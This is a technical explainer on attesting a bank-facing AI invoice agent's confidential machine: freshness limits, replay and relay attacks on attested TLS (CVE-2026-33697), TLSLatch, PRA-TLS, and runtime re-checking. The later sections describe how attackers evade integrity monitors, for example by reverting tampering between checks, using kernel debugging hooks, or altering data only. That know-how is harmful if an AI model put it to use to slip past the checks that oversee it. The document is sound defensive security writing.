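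If the verifier refuses evidence with an apparent age of 55 seconds or more, any evidence it accepts is less than 60 seconds old, even when the machine's clock is 5 seconds fast. However, the verifier will also refuse some evidence that is less than 60 seconds old from legitimate machines with slow clocks. For example, if a machine's clock is 5 seconds slow, evidence that is 50 seconds old appears to be 55 seconds old, and the verifier refuses it.

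| Limit on apparent age | Oldest evidence that can pass | Youngest evidence that the verifier may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 55 seconds | Just under 60 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 60 seconds | Just under 65 seconds | 55 seconds |
| 65 seconds | Just under 70 seconds | 60 seconds |

Birkholz and colleagues advise making the age limit large enough to cover the permitted clock difference, so that evidence from honest agents isn't refused. For a payment credential, the bank should instead subtract the difference from the limit, because an honest agent that is refused can sign new evidence and try again within seconds.

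The verifier also needs a limit in the other direction. When the machine's clock is fast, new evidence can carry a time up to 5 seconds in the future, and its apparent age is negative. A verifier that checks only for an age under 55 seconds would also accept evidence dated an hour ahead, and would go on accepting it for almost 61 minutes. The complete check is

−5 seconds ≤ verifier's time − timestamp < 55 seconds

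This stops one report from staying valid for an hour, but the attacker can still present each of the 10,080 stockpiled reports at the right moment. Only a nonce or a clock that the attacker can't set prevents that.

An attacker can record evidence at 12:00:00 and present it again at 12:00:30, and the copy will still pass the age check. To prevent this, the verifier has to store a hash of each report it accepts and reject any repeats. Under the limits above, a report can pass for at most 60 seconds on the verifier's clock, so the verifier can delete each hash after a minute. At 200 requests a second and 32 bytes per hash, the list takes up about 384 kilobytes.

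The verifier should hash only the part of the report that the signature covers. AMD's processors sign with the ECDSA algorithm, and anyone can turn a valid ECDSA signature into a second valid signature on the same data. If the hash included the signature, a replayed report could look new. The machine should also add a request number so that two genuine reports from the same second differ. If the bank runs several verifiers, they have to share the list, or an attacker can present a copy of the same report to each of them.

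### How caching adds to the age

Reusing a result, as the passport model allows, means relying on older evidence. Suppose the machine signs its evidence at 12:00:00. The verifier issues a result at 12:00:04 that is valid for 300 seconds, and the bank acts on it at 12:04:30. The result is then 266 seconds old and valid for another 34 seconds, while the evidence is 270 seconds old. If the machine started at 09:00, the launch measurement is more than three hours old.

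A bank that looks only at an unexpired result may not notice that the evidence behind it is older than the bank's 60-second limit. The verifier can prevent this by counting the expiry time from when the evidence was produced instead of when it signed the result. If the evidence was produced at 12:00:00 and the result was signed at 12:00:04, the result must expire at 12:01:00, which leaves it valid for 56 seconds.

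In the worst case, the verifier accepts evidence with a true age of almost 65 seconds and then issues a result valid for 300 seconds. The bank may then act on evidence that is almost 365 seconds old, or almost 370 if the bank's clock is 5 seconds behind the verifier's.

The credential lets the agent act on old evidence for even longer. If the bank issues a payment credential at 12:04:30 that is valid for ten minutes, the agent can still move money at 12:14:30, based on evidence that is 870 seconds old. The certificates in the IETF draft can have the same problem on a larger scale. The authority may require a nonce less than 600 seconds old, then issue a certificate that is valid for a year but shows only that the device was in good order when it applied.

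Many verifiers issue results as Entity Attestation Tokens (EATs), an IETF format that can also contain evidence. An EAT can include the time of issue (`iat`), an expiry time (`exp`) and a nonce (`eat_nonce`). Spina and colleagues rely on the nonce to keep hardware reports fresh. Both time fields are optional in the older token formats they come from, so the bank's policy has to reject tokens that lack either one. The bank can also refuse a token before it expires. The verifier, which the bank trusts, sets the expiry time in a result, but the machine being examined sets it in evidence, where it is no more reliable than that machine's clock.

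### Clocks that the operator can't set

Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have no trustworthy clock of their own. In a confidential virtual machine, the hypervisor normally supplies the time, but it is also one of the possible attackers.

This matters even when the bank uses nonces, because the agent's machine may have to check dates itself. In WhatsApp's service, one protected machine connects to others and checks the transparency log's approvals of their software. Bakos Lang and colleagues warned that adding the missing expiry check wouldn't be enough, because a malicious hypervisor could set the clock back to make an old, vulnerable image look current.

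They suggested using the phone's clock. The phone's owner has no reason to deceive a service that protects their own messages. Meta's fix takes the later of the phone's time and the machine's own, and rejects approvals older than 90 days. Suppose the phone correctly shows 1 June, the hypervisor has set the machine's clock to 1 March, and an image was approved on 15 February. The approval is 14 days old by the machine's clock but 106 days old by the phone's, so the machine rejects the image. A hypervisor that sets the clock forward only causes an outage, because valid approvals then look expired.

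Meta's current design also gives the virtual machine a better clock. Secure TSC, a feature of AMD's processors, counts elapsed time in a way the hypervisor can't influence. When the virtual machine starts, it gets the time from a server over Network Time Security, a protocol that authenticates the server's response, and then uses the counter to keep time. The hypervisor still carries the network traffic and could delay the response, but the virtual machine can time the round trip with the counter, and the clock's error can't exceed the round-trip time. If the response takes more than a second or two, the virtual machine can send another request.

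A TPM also has a clock, which counts the milliseconds the TPM has had power but doesn't show the date. Each quote includes this count and two counters that record restarts. The machine's owner can move the clock forward but not back. A flag shows whether a sudden loss of power may have made the clock lose time.

These values help the verifier compare two quotes from the same TPM. If the reset counter has gone from 41 to 42, the machine has rebooted between the quotes, and the verifier should replay the new event log from the beginning. If a quote's clock value is lower than one the verifier has already seen, the quote is older, and the verifier can reject it as a likely replay. A higher value shows only that the quote is later than the previous one, and an attacker may still have held it back for a day. If the TPM is a virtual one in the cloud company's hypervisor, the company can set all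 of these values as it likes.

A machine's clock can still be used to date evidence if it runs reliably but shows the wrong time. Birkholz and colleagues suggest using one nonce to find the difference between that clock and the verifier's, and timestamps after that. Suppose the bank, as the verifier, sends a nonce at 12:00:00.0 and at 12:00:00.4 receives evidence with a counter value of 8,000.0 seconds. The machine read that value at some point within those 0.4 seconds, so later evidence with a counter value of 8,090.0 dates from between 12:01:30.0 and 12:01:30.4, plus or minus any drift between the clocks. The bank has to send a new nonce each time the machine restarts.

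### Matching the limit to the possible harm

No limit removes the gap entirely, because the machine's state can change immediately after it signs, as Birkholz and colleagues point out. The bank should therefore first estimate the loss an altered agent could cause before the evidence becomes too old, then choose a method and a limit that keep that loss tolerable.

Suppose each credential can be used to transfer at most $2,000, and the bank will issue the same agent one credential per second. An attacker who has a copy of the approved agent's private key replaces that agent just after it has signed its evidence.

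| What the bank accepts | Credentials the attacker can obtain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| A cached result, valid for 300 seconds | 300 | $600,000 |
| Timestamped evidence that can pass for 60 seconds, with no record of earlier use | 60 | $120,000 |
| Evidence with a nonce that works once | 1 | $2,000 |

Most of the improvement comes from accepting each piece of evidence only once. Shortening the timestamp window from 60 seconds to 30 would halve the loss, while a single-use nonce would divide it by 60. For the invoice agent, the bank should send a new nonce for every credential and accept each nonce only once. The time limit should be slightly longer than the slowest honest machine needs to answer. The credential should expire soon after the payment it is for, since the attacker can use it until it expires.

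Where the harm is small and builds up gradually, the bank can choose a longer window by dividing the loss it can tolerate by the rate at which an altered agent could cause it. If an agent can only look up payment statuses, at two a second, and the bank can accept the exposure of 600, the window is 300 seconds. The bank can then use a cached result, provided that the 300 seconds start when the evidence is signed. For a large group of its own agents with similarly limited access, the bank could use epoch identifiers instead of tracking a nonce for each agent. Timestamps from the agent's machine are a last resort for anything that moves money, and are acceptable only if neither the software firm nor the cloud company can set the machine's clock.

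## Tying the evidence to the agent's connection and its actions

Suppose the software firm runs two machines. One is a genuine confidential virtual machine running the approved invoice agent. The other runs an altered agent without the account-number check. The altered agent connects to the bank. When the bank sends a nonce, the altered agent passes it to the approved machine, which returns a signed report about itself. The altered agent forwards the report to the bank. The platform is genuine, the image is on the allow-list and the report is less than a second old, so the bank sends the payment credential to the altered agent.

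This is a relay attack. The nonce shows when the processor signed the report, but not which machine is at the other end of the connection. To tie the report to the bank's connection, the approved software must itself compute a value specific to that connection. An image that accepted the value from outside would produce valid evidence for anyone's connection.

An ordinary certificate doesn't solve the problem either. Spina and colleagues point out that a compromised host, or a machine with no TEE, can present a valid one. In this case, the firm owns both machines and can install the same certificate on each.

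### What the two ends of a connection agree on

A TLS connection begins with a handshake. In the current version, TLS 1.3, it goes roughly as follows.

1. The client, which opens the connection, sends a random number and a key share, gˣ. It calculates the share from a secret number x that it has chosen for this connection.
2. The server replies with its own random number and its own share, gʸ. Each side combines its secret with the other's share and gets the same value, gˣʸ. An eavesdropper who sees both shares can't calculate it.
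3. Both sides derive handshake traffic keys from this shared secret and the messages so far. These keys encrypt the rest of the handshake.
4. The server sends its certificate and signs the messages so far with the certificate's private key.
5. Both sides derive application traffic keys, which encrypt the data that follows, such as a payment credential.

The certificate's private key may stay in use for months, while the key-exchange secrets x and y are used for only one connection. Someone who steals the certificate's key can impersonate the server in new connections but can't use the key to decrypt a connection between a client and the real server.

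### Seven ways to bind evidence during the handshake

Protocols that add attestation to TLS are called attested TLS. Many of them use intra-handshake attestation, in which the server sends its evidence as part of the handshake. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) used ProVerif, a protocol-checking program similar to Tamarin, to test whether such evidence belongs to the connection that carries it.

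They set three goals, one for each kind of secret in the handshake:

- **G1:** the evidence belongs to the shared secret, gˣʸ.
- **G2:** the evidence belongs to the client's handshake traffic key.
- **G3:** the evidence belongs to the client's application traffic key.

Each goal has the same form. If a client and a server both connect the same piece of evidence with a secret, it must be the same secret:

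client(evidence, s₁) and server(evidence, s₂) ⇒ s₁ = s₂

A relay attack breaks this rule. The victim shares one secret with the attacker, the approved machine has another, and the same evidence appears in both places. A method that meets G3 also meets G2, and one that meets G2 also meets G1.

The seven methods differ in what the server puts in the report's caller-supplied field. The table combines the results with the list of users from the IETF draft *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, 2026). The "early exporter" is a value that both sides calculate from the client's first message.

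| What the report includes | Who uses it | Goals met |
|---|---|---|
| The client's TLS random number | Meta | None |
| A separate attestation nonce from the client | Nobody named | None |
| The early exporter | Nobody named | G1 |
| The server's public key | Nobody named | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | Nobody named | G1 |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Edgeless Systems, Cocos AI and a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype | None |
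| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An IETF draft, since withdrawn | G1 |

None of the seven methods meets G3, and all of them allow relay attacks. The researchers also propose their own method, which changes the server's signature message and meets G1 and G2. They argue that G2 is still not enough. The handshake traffic key protects the client's last handshake message, but the secret the client wants to protect is sent later, under the application traffic key.

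G3 is hard to meet because the server produces its evidence before the application traffic keys exist. Those keys depend on every message up to the end of the server's part of the handshake. Sardar says G3 may be unachievable for intra-handshake attestation without further assumptions, but doesn't claim to have proved it impossible.

The analysis treats the attested machine as the server, as is usual in confidential computing. The invoice agent is the client, because it opens the connection to the bank. The bank faces the same question with the roles reversed, but the published results don't directly cover that case.

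### CVE-2026-33697

The work led to an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. An attacker can use the flaw to make a client accept evidence from a different machine, and can then read what the client sends.

The attacker has to be able to redirect the client's traffic but doesn't need physical access to any hardware. Where the report covers the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. The attacker can then present the genuine machine's public key, which will match the evidence about that machine. A new nonce doesn't help, because the genuine machine will answer it. Sardar and colleagues say the private key might get out if someone other than the agent supplies it when the machine starts, or if a bug in the code leaks it. An attack on the processor or its memory could also expose the key.

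The most worrying case for the bank is that the software firm already has the invoice agent's key and doesn't need to steal it. Firms often install one certificate and key on a whole group of machines, and if the software firm does this with the invoice agent, its altered agent can use the same key. The approved image therefore has to generate its own key inside the TEE and offer no way to export it.

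Sardar lists these responses, in a timeline that ends on 29 July 2026.

| Product or specification | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Acknowledged the flaw in December 2025, described it publicly in February 2026 and issued an advisory in March, with a severity of 7.8 |
| Privasys's versions of two TLS libraries | Acknowledged in July that the flaw applied to them |
| The Confidential Computing Consortium's prototype | Maintainers declared it vulnerable and archived it in July |
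| The IETF draft behind that prototype | Authors withdrew it in July |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Issued an advisory in July, with a severity of 7.4 |
| Meta's Private Processing | None listed |

Sardar lists Meta as binding evidence to the client's random number alone, the fix WhatsApp adopted against replay. But in the design that Hess and colleagues audited, the report also covered a hash of the server's public key. If it still does, an attacker also needs the matching private key. That combination isn't safe either, according to Sardar (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, a series of messages to an IETF mailing list. Sardar adds that Trail of Bits' audit missed the problem because it didn't use formal methods.

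Sardar calls attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, and compares the score of 7.5 with lower scores for attacks on processors, such as Fabricked. The scores are poor evidence for this because AMD's rating of Fabricked understates what the researchers achieved. Stronger evidence is that several vendors accepted the finding and other IETF participants reproduced it. Sardar reports other flaws, still under disclosure, and expects one to score 9.8.

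### Attesting after the handshake

Sardar's remedy is to attest after the handshake, when the application traffic keys exist. In their slides, Sardar and Tirumaleswar Reddy (cited as Usama and Tiru, 2026) describe a version based on exported authenticators, an existing way to prove an additional identity over an open TLS connection.

1. The two sides complete an ordinary handshake.
2. The client sends a request containing a new value.
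3. The server replies with a certificate, a signature and a final check value, and includes its hardware evidence.

The reply depends on a secret that both sides derive from the connection once it is established, so a reply made for one connection fails on another. TLS itself stays the same, and the client can repeat the request later without reconnecting. The drawback is that the connection opens before the client has verified what is at the other end, so the application has to hold back anything sensitive until the evidence passes.

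*Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS)*, an IETF draft by Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), proposes a hybrid that attests both during and after the handshake. Its practical advantage is that a client can refuse an unapproved machine before the connection opens. Sardar objects that one attestation immediately after the handshake would serve the same purpose, and says he knows of no security property that the hybrid adds. He considers the extra complexity a risk in itself.

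Sheffer and colleagues' draft builds on the one that its authors withdrew in July. It changes the value that binds the evidence and adds attestation after the handshake. A September revision of *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026) objects that the new value still contains no shared secret and so doesn't prevent relay attacks. Sheffer and colleagues have kept the hybrid design and published another version on 20 September.

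Sardar isn't a neutral judge, since he is also an author of the competing post-handshake draft. Spina and colleagues describe post-handshake attestation as proven secure against relay attacks, but in their August draft, Sardar and his colleagues say only that they believe it can meet G3.

### Whether the server's public key is enough

Spina and colleagues see less of a problem with binding evidence to a public key. Their draft requires the evidence to include a commitment to the TLS public key, such as a hash, which the client must check against the certificate. They call this binding "transitively sound" because the evidence identifies the public key, and only the holder of the matching private key can complete the handshake and derive the session's keys.

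Sardar and Spina and colleagues agree that the binding fails if the private key leaks. Sardar wants a protocol that stays safe after the leak, while Spina and colleagues treat the key's protection as a condition for the operator to meet and disclose. A key in hardware-isolated storage that even the virtual machine's kernel can't read gives more assurance than one in ordinary memory. Operators must also state whether they attest during or after the handshake and, if during, how they handle relay attacks.

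Researchers have published many attacks on protected memory, so the bank should plan for a leak. Tying the evidence to a single connection limits the damage, because an attacker then needs more than a stolen certificate key to impersonate the agent.

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, suggests that the verifier instead attest each TEE before any connection exists and give a secret only to those that pass. The TEEs then use the secret to set up a private channel. Van Lare, whose employer Anjuna sells this approach, argues that an impostor can't join because it never received the secret. But the verifier still needs a key tied to the evidence to deliver the secret to the right machine. And anyone who later extracts the secret can impersonate an attested machine, just as they could with a leaked TLS key.

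### The state of the IETF's work

The IETF set up a working group, Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT), to standardise a solution. The charter it circulated when forming the group rules out changes to TLS's existing messages or how it derives keys. That probably excludes the method Sardar and colleagues proposed for meeting G2, because their method alters the server's signature message.

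The IETF's SEAT group hasn't chosen a protocol. In late October 2026, its *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page listed only one adopted document, which covers goals and use cases. The hybrid draft, the post-handshake draft and a draft on proxies were still proposals from individuals.

*Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026), an earlier version of the adopted document, puts binding to the connection first among its goals and cites CVE-2026-33697 as the reason. In one use case, which closely resembles the bank's, an AI agent with an open connection must present fresh evidence tied to that connection before it does something with serious consequences, such as starting a payment. Ideally it does so without a new handshake, which isn't possible with a protocol that attests only during the handshake.

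Mihalcea also wants attestation to add to ordinary authentication, not replace it. Two of the software firm's customers may use the same approved image. If their agents don't also present a certificate or another proof of identity, the bank could give one customer's credential to the other's agent.

### TLSLatch: attesting one connection's key share

A bank that can't wait for a standard has some research designs to look at. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, present TLSLatch, which binds evidence to the server's key share, gʸ, instead of its certificate. The caller-supplied field contains

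hash(server's role, type of key exchange, gʸ)

A program inside the server's virtual machine monitors the handshake from outside the TLS library. It attests a key share only if an active connection on that machine has just sent it, and never accepts a share that somebody submits. On the client, a gate lets the first handshake message through and holds back everything after it. The client calculates the same hash from the share it received. If the evidence passes, the gate opens and does nothing more. Otherwise, it discards the data it held back.

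An attacker with a stolen certificate key can still start a connection with their own share, but the approved machine won't attest that share. If the attacker forwards the approved machine's share instead, they can't read the data without stealing y, which exists only for that connection.

This method uses the same chain of reasoning as Spina and colleagues' binding, but starts from a much shorter-lived key. It isn't among the seven methods that Sardar and colleagues analysed. Gu and colleagues support it with a written proof rather than a machine-checked one. The proof assumes that the approved kernel and TLS library generate the secret properly and keep it inside the TEE. The method gives no protection if the attacker controls a machine that the client's policy accepts and that will reveal the data.

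TLSLatch was tested on a confidential virtual machine with a processor from the Chinese manufacturer Hygon, and on Linux, Windows and macOS clients. It added 2.9 to 5.8 milliseconds to a one-kilobyte request. Most of the work happens once per connection, so a 64-megabyte transfer took only 0.4% to 4.6% longer than with plain TLS.

The processor is the bottleneck, because it takes about 3.4 milliseconds to generate each report. With 64 requests running at once, the server handled 271 a second, about 9% of the rate with plain TLS. A batch mode, which attests many connections together, reached 94% of the plain TLS rate. But in batch mode the client sends its data before it checks the evidence, and confirmation took more than four seconds on average. The bank can't use that mode for a credential that moves money immediately.

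TLSLatch can also attest both ends of a connection, using the client's share gˣ in the same way. The bank needs this because the agent is the client. Attesting both ends raised the time for a small request between two virtual machines from 6.1 to 8.9 milliseconds.

### PRA-TLS: attesting the program around an enclave

Substitution can also happen inside one machine. If the software firm puts only the payment code in an Intel SGX enclave, the rest of the agent runs outside it. A malicious program could then call the genuine enclave with false inputs, and the enclave's evidence would still be valid. *PRA-TLS* describes a protocol that also attests the calling program.

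A trusted background program, the attester daemon, hashes the calling program's code and obtains a TPM quote for the machine's boot software. Both pieces of evidence include the verifier's nonce. The payment enclave must then check that the daemon is on the same machine, because otherwise the malicious program could fetch good evidence from another machine. SGX can derive a secret key that depends on the processor and on who signed the enclave. The daemon has a small enclave of its own, which encrypts the nonce with that key. The payment enclave does the same and compares the results, which match only if both enclaves are on the same machine.

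The designers used Tamarin to check the protocol against replay, tampering, forgery and relay, and found no attack. But they modeled the TLS connection as already secure, so the proof covers a relay between the enclave and the daemon but not the kind that Sardar and colleagues found between the evidence and the connection.

The protocol also requires the bank to trust the machine's Linux kernel, which SGX normally makes unnecessary. If the bank doesn't trust whoever runs the machine, this removes much of the benefit of using an enclave.

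| | TLSLatch | PRA-TLS |
|---|---|---|
| What it attests | A confidential virtual machine at one or both ends | An enclave, the program that calls it and the boot software |
| What ties the evidence to the connection | The key share for this connection | The certificate's public key and the verifier's nonce |
| Software the bank has to trust | The kernel, the TLS library and the observing program, all inside the TEE | The kernel, the boot software and the daemon, outside the enclave |
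| Typical time for a connection | 6 to 13 milliseconds, including a small request | 1,301 milliseconds, against 2.8 for plain TLS |
| Security argument | Written proof | Tamarin, with TLS assumed secure |

The times come from different hardware and measure different work, so they don't show that one protocol is 100 times more efficient. PRA-TLS creates a new certificate for each connection, and generating an RSA key pair for it took 171 milliseconds. An extra second is tolerable for an agent that pays a few invoices an hour. If the agent runs in a confidential virtual machine, the bank doesn't have the problem that PRA-TLS solves, because the virtual machine holds the whole program.

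### Load balancers that end the connection

All these methods assume that the TLS connection runs from the bank to the agent's TEE, but there is often equipment in between. Many load balancers, which spread connections over several machines, decrypt the traffic, inspect it and open a new TLS connection to the machine they choose. Web firewalls, gateways and content delivery networks can do the same.

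The bank then shares its keys with the intermediary, but the agent's evidence describes a different connection, so the check correctly fails. Spina and colleagues call this a fundamental constraint and estimate that it affects most real deployments. They describe three workarounds.

A simpler load balancer forwards the encrypted data without decrypting it, so the original connection stays intact, but it can't route requests by web address or inspect their contents. Spina and colleagues recommend this option where the load balancer only has to share work among similar machines.

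With **an inner channel**, the two ends agree on a second key inside the outer connection, and the evidence covers that key. The intermediary sees only encrypted data. Gu and colleagues report that Alibaba Cloud's confidential model service works this way. No standard exists yet, and encrypting everything twice takes time. In Gu and colleagues' tests, TLSLatch completed 64-megabyte transfers 44% to 82% faster than their set-up of Alibaba's method.

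An organisation can attest its own load balancer and bind it to the machine behind. The client then has to trust the load balancer to behave correctly, so the assurance is weaker than with a direct connection.

If the bank's own load balancer decrypts incoming traffic, it can check the binding and pass the result to the payment service over the bank's internal network. The bank should insist on a direct connection or an inner channel if a gateway on the software firm's side decrypts the traffic, because the firm could connect an altered agent to that gateway.

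TLS session resumption can also undo the binding. It lets a client that has connected before reconnect with less set-up, and the client may send data with its first message. Anyone who copies that early data can send it again, and if several machines share session keys, a different machine may accept it. Spina and colleagues require operators to disable early data wherever the connection relies on attestation, or to reject it and run a full handshake. Resumption without early data creates new keys, but the client still relies on old evidence. The bank can refuse to resume sessions, which adds a few milliseconds to each payment.

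### Tying the evidence to a payment

A connection binding shows which machine the bank is talking to, but it leaves no proof that a particular payment request came from that machine. The bank may need that proof months later in a dispute. Sokolov tested a way to link a payment request to the machine that sent it.

He starts with a signed record of what an agent did, who authorised it and what the outcome was. The machine hashes the outcome with a new nonce from the verifier and puts the hash in the TPM quote's field for caller-supplied data. The TPM's signature then covers the outcome, the nonce and the registers that describe the machine's software. Three of his four cases mentioned earlier test the platform, and the last tests the action.

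| Case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Approved state and new nonce | Attested |
| Changed measurement for the model | Contested: the signature is valid, but the registers don't match |
| Old quote presented against a new nonce | Expired |
| False outcome presented with a genuine quote | Rejected, because the quote covers a different hash |

Nobody can keep a valid quote and attach a different outcome to it.

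Sokolov combines each platform verdict with a separate verdict on the action, which can be authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate. An action can be both authorised and contested, meaning that the agent's own log looks correct but the hardware evidence shows that the machine wasn't running the software the operator claimed. All the records in his experiment counted as authorised, so he didn't test combinations with unauthorised or indeterminate actions.

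The experiment demonstrates the method on a small scale. It used an emulated TPM, a simplified verifier, an invented action record and a stand-in value instead of a real model file. The replayed quote tested only one of the ways evidence can expire. Even with a real TPM, the bank would have to rely on the approved image to let only the agent's runtime submit outcomes for signing.

The quote also doesn't show that the model would give the same answer again. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an auditor who reruns the model on the same invoice may get a different result. Sokolov explains that the machine would also have to record the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator for the output to be reproduced. Even then, the auditor would need the same numerical software and hardware behaviour, because parallel processors can add numbers in different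 orders and round them differently.

The bank doesn't need to reproduce the model's reasoning in order to limit a payment. It can ask the runtime to put this value in the processor's report:

hash(bank's nonce, connection value, payment request)

The connection value is a number derived from a secret, and only the two ends of this TLS connection can calculate it. The payment request states the invoice number, the account and the amount. The bank checks all three parts and issues a credential that works only for that payment. Omega's reports similarly cover the user's input and the result.

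This also protects the bank if the connection binding fails. Suppose the altered agent has stolen enough keys to relay evidence and requests a $1,900 payment to an account that isn't on the customer's supplier list. It needs a report that covers this request, but the approved runtime checks the account number first and won't produce one. The altered agent can still relay a request that the approved agent would make anyway, but the credential it receives can pay only the supplier named in that request.

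## Re-checking an agent while it runs

Suppose the invoice agent starts at 09:00 from an approved image on a genuine processor. At 11:00 it opens an invoice that exploits a bug in its PDF reader. An attacker takes control of the running program and disables the account-number check in memory. At 11:05 the bank sends a new nonce, and the processor signs a valid report that still contains the approved launch measurement from 09:00. The evidence is fresh and belongs to the bank's connection, but the agent will now request payments to any account.

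A program's memory can change after the program is measured, a problem engineers call the gap between time of check and time of use (TOCTOU). Bratus and colleagues explored this gap for TPMs in *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing* (2008). Their prototype used the Xen hypervisor to watch for such changes.

Running an agent in a TEE doesn't remove the need to re-check it, because a TEE protects against the host but not against an attacker who sends malicious input in, say, an invoice. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues point out in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (2026) that Linux inside a confidential virtual machine is just as vulnerable to rootkits and malicious input as Linux anywhere else.

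### What a running machine can report

The MITRE draft's runtime layer collects several kinds of evidence after boot. Each has blind spots, most of which Spina and colleagues acknowledge.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| IMA log entries for newly loaded files | An unapproved program or library | Code changed in memory, and many scripts |
| Hashes of kernel tables, and a list of kernel modules | A rootkit that redirects kernel routines or adds a module | Hooks that use the kernel's own debugging features |
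| Deeper checks of kernel memory | A rootkit that edits the kernel's internal records | Attacks on the agent that leave the kernel alone |
| Process and network events | An unexpected command shell, or a connection to an unlisted address | An attacker who stays within the agent's normal behaviour |

An entry in the IMA log doesn't guarantee what the file contains now, as Keylime's *Attestation Security* warns.

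The kernel hashes cover structures that should not change after boot, such as the system call table, which lists the routines that programs use to request services from the kernel. A rootkit can change an entry so that a request to read a file runs the attacker's code first. The new hash would differ from the one taken at boot. But an attacker with enough privileges can get the same effect without changing the table by using kprobes or ftrace, two Linux debugging features. The draft tells operators to list the active hooks as well, or disclose that they don't.

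The Linux Kernel Integrity Measurer (LKIM) checks kernel memory more deeply. An attacker may get in through an unknown flaw, but to keep control they usually have to alter the kernel's data or the order in which it runs code. Thomas and colleagues argue that the kernel has relatively few places suitable for such changes, and LKIM inspects them repeatedly. The researchers combined LKIM with IMA, SELinux and a TPM on a system that filters messages between two networks. Attestation reduced performance by about 1.3%.

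The draft monitors process and network events with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel. The invoice agent should contact only a few addresses, so a connection to any other is suspicious. Operators can start in a learning mode, in which a deviation only raises an alert. The monitor doesn't read the content of permitted connections, so an attacker could still smuggle data out, for example inside the domain names the agent looks up.

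The most worrying omission for the bank is an attack that changes only data. Spina and colleagues give the example of changing a flag that marks a user as an administrator. In the invoice agent, an attacker could flip the value that records whether an account number matched the supplier list. That change starts no program, opens no new connection and leaves the kernel untouched. If the bank has a copy of the customer's signed list, it should repeat the account-number check on its own servers, where the attacker can't reach it.

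### Changes that an attacker reverses between checks

Suppose the monitor hashes the kernel tables at 12:00:00 and again at 12:01:00. If an attacker alters a table at 12:00:05, makes a false payment, and restores the table at 12:00:50, both hashes will be correct and the monitor won't detect the change.

A log can reveal an attack that a later snapshot would miss. If an attacker loads a malicious program from disk, its entry stays in the IMA log even after they delete the file. An attack that happens entirely in memory leaves no such entry.

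Unpredictable timing also helps. A check at a random moment in each minute has a one-in-six chance of catching a ten-second change within that minute. Over ten such attacks, the chance of catching at least one is about 84%.

An attacker who controls the kernel may notice the request for a check and undo any tampering before answering. Thomas and colleagues list such repairs among the attacks that an attestation system must withstand. One defence is to run the monitor where the agent's kernel can't see or change it. On AMD processors, the MITRE draft allows the program that appraises the evidence to run at a higher privilege level than that kernel.

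### MITRE's schedule for repeated checks

Spina and colleagues recommend collecting runtime evidence every 60 seconds by default. Operators can change the interval but must disclose it, so the bank knows how old a verdict may be. A service called the publisher signs each verdict and sends it to the relying party.

- **Silence limit.** If a machine sends no evidence for twice the interval, or 120 seconds by default, the publisher reports a failure and the relying party withdraws its trust. The relying party also sets a time limit for the publisher itself, in case an attacker has silenced it.
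- **Event numbers.** Each verdict has a higher number than the last. If the bank has already seen number 5,041, it rejects number 5,040, so nobody can replay an old pass to hide a new failure.
- **On-demand checks.** The bank can request a check at any time, for example after a warning about a new attack. It gets the same evidence under the same rules.
- **Reboots.** A restart resets the event numbers and cancels all existing trust. The machine has to pass a complete new attestation. Otherwise, an attacker could reboot it into altered software and benefit from the trust that the approved software had earned.

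A failure overrides any earlier pass, even one that hasn't expired. Under the draft, the verdicts also go into a public log, so a publisher that suppressed a failure would leave a visible discrepancy.

### How long a compromised agent can keep its access

The silence limit and the credential's lifetime add up. Suppose the bank issues 300-second credentials that it can't revoke.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
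| 12:00:00 | The machine sends its last good report |
| 12:00:01 | An attacker takes over the agent and stops the reports |
| Just before 12:02:00 | The bank still trusts the agent and issues a credential |
| 12:02:00 | The silence limit passes, and the bank withdraws its trust |
| Just before 12:07:00 | The credential expires |

The attacker can therefore have access for up to 120 + 300 = 420 seconds after the last good report. Spina and colleagues recommend that workload credentials last no more than two to three times the interval, or 120 to 180 seconds here. A 120-second credential would reduce the total to 240 seconds.

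The total also depends on how the bank finds out. These figures ignore network and processing delays.

| Case | Latest access with a 300-second credential |
|---|---|
| The next scheduled check detects the attack | 360 seconds after the last good report |
| The agent goes silent | 420 seconds |
| The agent goes silent, but the bank requires a new check before every credential | 300 seconds |
| The attack evades every check | No limit |

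For the invoice agent, the bank should require a new runtime check before each credential is issued and keep the scheduled checks to catch problems between payments. The last row is another reason to limit each credential to one payment.

### Acting on the verdict

A verdict protects the bank only if a change in it triggers a response. For example, the key management service that releases decryption keys to an attested machine can revoke them after a failure. Spina and colleagues say that the agent then becomes effectively inert. But revocation can't erase a key that an attacker has already copied from memory. For the most sensitive data, the service should keep the key and perform each decryption itself, so that it can refuse the next request after a failure.

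The key service also has to identify which program is requesting a key. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes the problem in Kubernetes, a system that distributes containers over many machines. Two agents on one machine share launch evidence, so a key service that relied on it alone could give one agent the other's keys. The company had to create a separate identity for each workload. Giving the invoice agent its own confidential virtual machine makes it simpler to identify.

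Another method is to tie the agent's identity credentials to the attestation verdict. SPIFFE is a standard for identifying programs to one another, and SPIRE is software that issues and renews SPIFFE credentials. In the MITRE draft's design, SPIRE issues or renews credentials as long as the machine passes attestation. After an alert, whether it does so depends on the operator's policy. After a failure, SPIRE issues no new credentials, and the operator revokes existing ones or lets them expire.

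SPIRE's built-in checks use information such as where the scheduler placed a program, so they can't replace hardware evidence. According to the draft, SPIFFE is also most useful between services in one deployment. If the software firm runs the SPIRE server, the firm decides which programs get credentials. The bank should therefore rely on its own verifier's result and use SPIFFE only as an additional identity.

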